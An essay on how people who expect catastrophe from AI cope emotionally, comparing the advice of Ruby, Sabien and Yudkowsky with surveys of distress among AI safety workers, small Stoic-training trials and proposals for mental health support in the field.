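Ruby attempted a fuller answer in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, posted in April 2025. Ruby compares living with a high P(doom) to loving someone who has a terminal illness and a small, uncertain number of years left, except that everyone has the illness, including Ruby. This was harder to bear because Ruby had hoped technology would let people now alive live for thousands of years, so the loss was much bigger than a few decades each. Ruby had also become a parent the year before, and didn't know whether the child would reach adolescence.

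### Accepting the feeling but not the situation

Ruby thinks people can tolerate almost any emotion and that fighting one, which Ruby calls Struggling, makes it worse. The alternative, Acceptance, is to let the feeling stay without treating its removal as urgent. Ruby adapted this from several related treatments, including acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to make room for painful feelings while acting on what they value. Ruby applies Acceptance only to the feeling, and still thinks the situation is bad and that people should try to change it. Duleba used the same word for coming to terms with a fact about the situation itself, namely how little one person controls.

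Ruby allows two ways of changing a painful feeling: making your beliefs more accurate, or changing the reality the feeling is about. Ruby rejects believing something false because it is comforting, and also rejects turning your attention elsewhere if that makes you worse at dealing with the problem. Ruby doesn't object to a gratitude journal, because it adds good things to a person's view without hiding the bad ones, but does object to drugs and addictive video games.

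The rule about attention is stricter for some people than for others. An alignment researcher who can't bear to read about new AI systems may spend a year on a problem that no longer matters. A retired bus driver who avoids the same news may do nothing worse because of it, so by Ruby's own test he has little reason to keep looking. Ruby thinks ordinary citizens can lobby their governments, but the driver could do that without thinking about doom most days. Ruby believes most people look at the danger far too little, and has chosen to err towards looking too much, even if it hurts.

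The first step is to make room for bad feelings, and the second is to pursue whatever value is still available. Ruby asks whether you would burn your last thousand dollars if a fire had already destroyed the other $999,000 of your million. Some of the remaining value can be enjoyed now, and some has to be prepared for later. Ruby thinks doom shifts the balance towards the present in theory, but that in practice the balance depends mostly on how much rest, company and play a person needs. Ruby also thinks people should work harder when their efforts are making progress and sacrifice less when they aren't. Under Yudkowsky's dignity points, by contrast, work counts equally whatever the odds of survival.

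Ruby warns that pessimism can be comforting. Many people would rather know that something bad will happen than be unsure about something less bad, and someone who has given up hope can't be disappointed by the next piece of news. A person may therefore raise their P(doom) partly to feel better, which breaks Ruby's rule as much as false hope does. Depression also makes people's predictions gloomier.

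For people who can think of nothing else, Ruby recommends exposure and response prevention, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder in which patients face what they dread without performing the rituals that relieve the dread. Here, they would face painful feelings about doom. One commenter thought this might be the wrong exposure for Ruby, because a person can also develop mental rituals for keeping their P(doom) high, and suggested privately imagining for one to five minutes that it was close to zero. The right exercise depends on which thought the person is avoiding, and a therapist is better placed to find that out than someone writing on a forum.

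### Ruby on Sabien

In a companion post, *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* (2025), Ruby says Sabien's essay conveys his approach better than most of the other pieces convey theirs. Ruby sees Sabien's approach as similar to Ruby's own, since both tell people to keep living by their values however bad the odds are.

A commenter called Logan said that one version of Sabien's idea seemed self-deceptive, but didn't elaborate. Ruby guessed that Logan's worry was that people who change their victory conditions only because they can't meet the old ones might be fooling themselves. Ruby wasn't sure that Sabien recommended this, and thought that doom should change people's strategy but not their values. Logan's objection is weak against readers who change only how they judge themselves and still want humanity to survive.

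Ruby had done something like this when Ruby's wife had cancer. Ruby did many things so that, if she died, there would be no looking back and thinking of something else that might have helped. She was well five years later. This standard was demanding because Ruby plainly wanted her to live, and like Sabien's, it has no natural limit.

Ruby found Mayer's account of being at peace with doom harder to follow. If you accept a feeling in order to get rid of it, you are technically still fighting it, though Ruby has found that this sometimes works anyway. Ruby also doubted that peace was the right aim, because the world is in a bad state and it seemed appropriate to feel bad about that until it improved.

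### Yudkowsky's three methods

Yudkowsky gives much less attention to his own feelings. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (2025), written at Raymond Arnold's request, he explained how he stays sane but predicted that almost nobody would be able to copy him.

His first method comes from writing fiction. A character who goes mad because the world is ending is a cliché, and he wouldn't write an intelligent character that way, so he chooses not to act that way himself.

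The second is to remember that the end of the world isn't about him. Yudkowsky recalls someone who, years before current AI methods existed, believed they were about to build a machine with general intelligence. After meeting him, they began agonising over having almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky thought they had merely found a new way to be the centre of the story. He had spent his own teenage years trying to speed up self-improving AI. He reviewed his mistakes and changed his policies, but made no great show of remorse.

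The third is simply to decide to stay sane. Yudkowsky thinks the brain holds something like a prediction of what a person will do next, and that this prediction helps produce the action. On the rare mornings when he uses this idea to get up, he pictures himself getting out of bed in a few moments and lets the picture turn into movement. He regards the picture as a plan, so he isn't lying to himself about how likely he is to get up. In the same way, he avoids picturing himself breaking down when the news gets worse. He suspects that people who keep telling themselves a breakdown would be natural are helping cause one.

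He doesn't claim that this works on all suffering. Touching a hot stove hurts no matter what a person expects, and someone whose brain makes too little of some chemical may need medication. For other suffering, he calls sanity "a skill issue", meaning that the problem may be solvable and that nobody should feel bad for not having solved it yet.

Sabien's advice changes how people judge themselves, while Yudkowsky's second method would have them think about something other than themselves. That could help a scrupulous person who can find a way to blame themselves under any standard. It could also hurt them if they conclude that being upset is self-centred.

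One commenter had once asked a friend with anorexia whether she had considered not being anorexic, and compared the advice to that. The friend thanked them two weeks later for helping to cure her, but the commenter still expected such advice to be useless to more than 95% of people in her position. Arnold had found Yudkowsky's version helpful because it reminded him that he could choose to be less melodramatic. Another reader said nothing in the post helped with their anxiety about everyone dying. They had once slept badly until their girlfriend pointed out that they were reading *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, at bedtime.

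### Knowing what to do

A commenter whom another reader identified as Kaj_Sotala thought Yudkowsky had described only half the problem, because staying sane also requires knowing what to do. The end of the world is so unlike anything people have prepared for that they may not know what a sane response would be. Someone whose sense of meaning depends on leaving a mark on a world that outlasts them could avoid melodrama and still not know how to spend next year.

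The reply, apparently from Yudkowsky, offered a base plan: "Stay still, die quietly." According to the reply, this is already better than going crazy, and anyone who thinks of a better plan can switch to it.

This advice is useful as a minimum, because someone frightened of what they might do in a panic needs a harmless default more than a philosophy. But it doesn't help someone who has lost their purpose, and others tried to fill that gap. One suggested that such a person could contribute to something bigger than themselves while it exists, since helping people now is worth as much as helping them after you are gone. Another thought sanity meant continuing to take in new information and act on it well, which is a much higher standard than not making a scene, and asked Yudkowsky what overall plan he was following. Sabien's advice to do your best has the same gap, since doing your best includes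 choosing what to work on.

### How common the distress is

Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post guessed, without data, that people who expect the end of the world don't normally go insane, and that many people with a high P(doom) stay calm and carry on with their lives. A small survey partly supports this. Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement website ClearerThinking.org, described it in a June 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers tackling large global problems.

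Greenberg's team surveyed people working on existential risk, AI, animal welfare and similar causes. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, most of them aged 25 to 45. Very few seemed to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression, but the median respondent chose six items from a list of psychological challenges connected with their work. The most common was difficulty switching off (68%), followed by imposter syndrome (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). Only 22% chose fear of death. Just over half said such problems hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

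These figures are rough. With 80 respondents, the 45% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points even in a random sample, and people who are struggling may be more likely to respond. The survey also mixes AI safety workers with people who worry about factory farms, and it has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of expecting a catastrophe from the effect of having an ambitious and insecure job. Sabien's effort standard might ease guilt and imposter syndrome, since both are judgments people make about themselves. But someone who already can't stop working needs permission to rest more than they need a reminder to do their best.

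Greenberg's advice is closer to Duleba's than to Sabien's. According to Rodriguez (2026), who interviewed him, by acceptance he means that you stop mentally rebelling against reality so that you can act, as a patient who will probably die might accept the odds and still do everything to improve them. Some respondents also said that starting concrete work had reduced their anxiety. Starting work may have helped, but people whose anxiety was already lifting would also find it easier to start.

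Studies of the wider public are even less informative about doom. For *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues surveyed 300 adults in Saudi Arabia through social media in the second half of 2023. They added a phrase about recent AI development to the start of every statement in a standard questionnaire about death, guilt, meaninglessness and similar worries. They reported that 96% of respondents feared death and 79% felt a sense of emptiness.

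These percentages are implausibly high, partly because of the scoring. The questionnaire has two or three statements on each worry, and an anxious answer to any one of them seems to have counted as having that worry. On emptiness, 57% gave the anxious answer to one statement and 52% to the other, but 79% gave it to at least one of the two. Much of the reported anxiety was probably about life in general, since nearly half the sample said they were unaware of recent AI such as ChatGPT.

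*The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, a survey of 1,151 people, separates nine kinds of worry and discusses lost jobs and lost personal agency as well as loss of control. A person can score high on AI anxiety without expecting anyone to die. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a review for psychiatrists, traces the anxiety to a lack of understanding or control. That definition also fits LessWrong's readers poorly, because many of them are frightened after years of study. Greenberg makes a related point about cognitive behavioural therapy, in which a therapist often asks the patient to weigh the evidence for a worry. This can dispel the fear that a friend dislikes you, but someone who has already weighed the evidence about AI and found it alarming is likely to remain just as alarmed.

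### Trials of similar advice

No published trial appears to have tested the advice of Sabien, Duleba, Ruby or Yudkowsky on people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. The closest evidence comes from Stoic training for other groups.

In *The Effectiveness of a Stoicism‐Based Educational Package on Psychological Distress and Self‐Efficacy*, Boostani, Momeni and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 dialysis patients in Birjand, Iran, to Stoic training or a control group. For eight weeks, the training group listened to a weekly 20-minute podcast drawn from Epictetus, Marcus Aurelius and later books, and discussed it at individual meetings. The control group received the podcasts only after the study. The researchers measured distress on a scale from 0 to 40 before the training and a month after it ended.

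Fifty patients completed the trial. Average distress fell from 15.2 to 10.2 in the trained group and rose from 13.7 to 15.2 in the control group. After adjusting for starting scores, blood pressure and education, Boostani and colleagues estimated the benefit at 4.75 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 8.9). The gap between the final scores is about 0.6 standard deviations, a moderate effect, though the paper gives 0.35, apparently from a different formula. The trained patients also became more confident that they could manage their illness.

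Dialysis patients are a better comparison than people with exaggerated worries, because the threat to their lives is real. But the trained patients also had a weekly conversation with someone who took an interest in them, and the control group didn't, so the company may have helped as much as the Stoicism. The patients knew which group they were in and rated their own distress. The confidence interval also includes benefits too small to notice. Alignment researchers may never learn whether their work made a difference, whereas a dialysis patient who sticks to a diet can see the results within weeks.

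MacLellan and Derakshan (2021) tried Stoic training on 45 people who worried a lot. They report in *The Effects of Stoic Training and Adaptive Working Memory Training* that it affected both rumination (going over the same distressing thoughts) and people's confidence in their own abilities. That is encouraging for anyone who keeps thinking they are failing, though the sample was again small.

In *Can stoic training develop medical student empathy and resilience?*, medical students practised negative visualisation, the Stoic exercise of imagining misfortunes in advance. This is the closest any of these studies comes to Duleba's method of grieving for a future. Students said the training encouraged them to plan and to trust their own abilities, but the study's measurements gave mixed results, with too few participants to settle the matter. The students were also imagining setbacks they might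 be able to prepare for, which is easier than imagining the loss of everyone they know.

Climate distress is a closer parallel, since the danger is real, shared, and mostly outside any one person's control. Williams and Samuel (2024), in *Acceptance and commitment therapy as an approach for working with climate distress*, make a conceptual case for the therapy that Ruby borrowed from, but they don't report a trial. *Experiences of undergoing internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy for climate change-related distress* cites some evidence that people who cope by drawing on their values and goals feel better and do more for the environment. Sabien and Ruby would both expect this. But the evidence is only correlational, and people who feel better may find it easier to act on their values.

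A more direct test is under way of CliMACT, a training programme for young people distressed about climate change that combines three sessions with a mental health professional and smartphone exercises. *Digital Training for Mental Health Promotion in Young People* sets out the plan for a first trial comparing CliMACT plus usual care with usual care alone in 50 people aged 14 to 25, mainly to find out whether a larger trial would be practicable. The registration of that larger trial, *Efficacy of CliMACT, a digital training for mental health promotion in youth*, describes the programme as feasible but notes that no trial has yet been big enough to show whether it works.

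A trial of Sabien's advice would have to be larger than any of these Stoic studies. If the advice reduced distress by 0.3 standard deviations, half the difference in the dialysis trial, researchers would need about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Recruiting that many would be hard in a field as small as AI safety, though not impossible if the trial also included worried readers who work in other fields.

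### Proposals for support

Meanwhile, some people in the field want to offer more than essays. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* is by someone who spent a summer at Constellation, a workplace shared by people from many AI safety organisations. The writer saw a fair amount of burnout there and wondered whether the field thinks as carefully about people after they join as it does about recruiting them.

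*Mental health support for those working on AI risks and policy?* proposes therapy or resilience sessions as part of fellowships, regular support inside organisations, and free services for anyone in the field. It estimates the total cost at about $300,000. Part of the aim is to stop newcomers from catastrophising, since some of the scenarios that frighten them require many unlikely things to go wrong together. A better grasp of the evidence could remove their fear, and even Ruby would count removing fear this way as legitimate. It would do less for people whose P(doom) is still high after they have checked the arguments. They may need help with guilt, sleep or grief instead.

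If there isn't enough money to support everyone at first, the organisers could allocate places by lottery and ask all the applicants how they are doing six months later. This would be fair and would start to show whether the support works.
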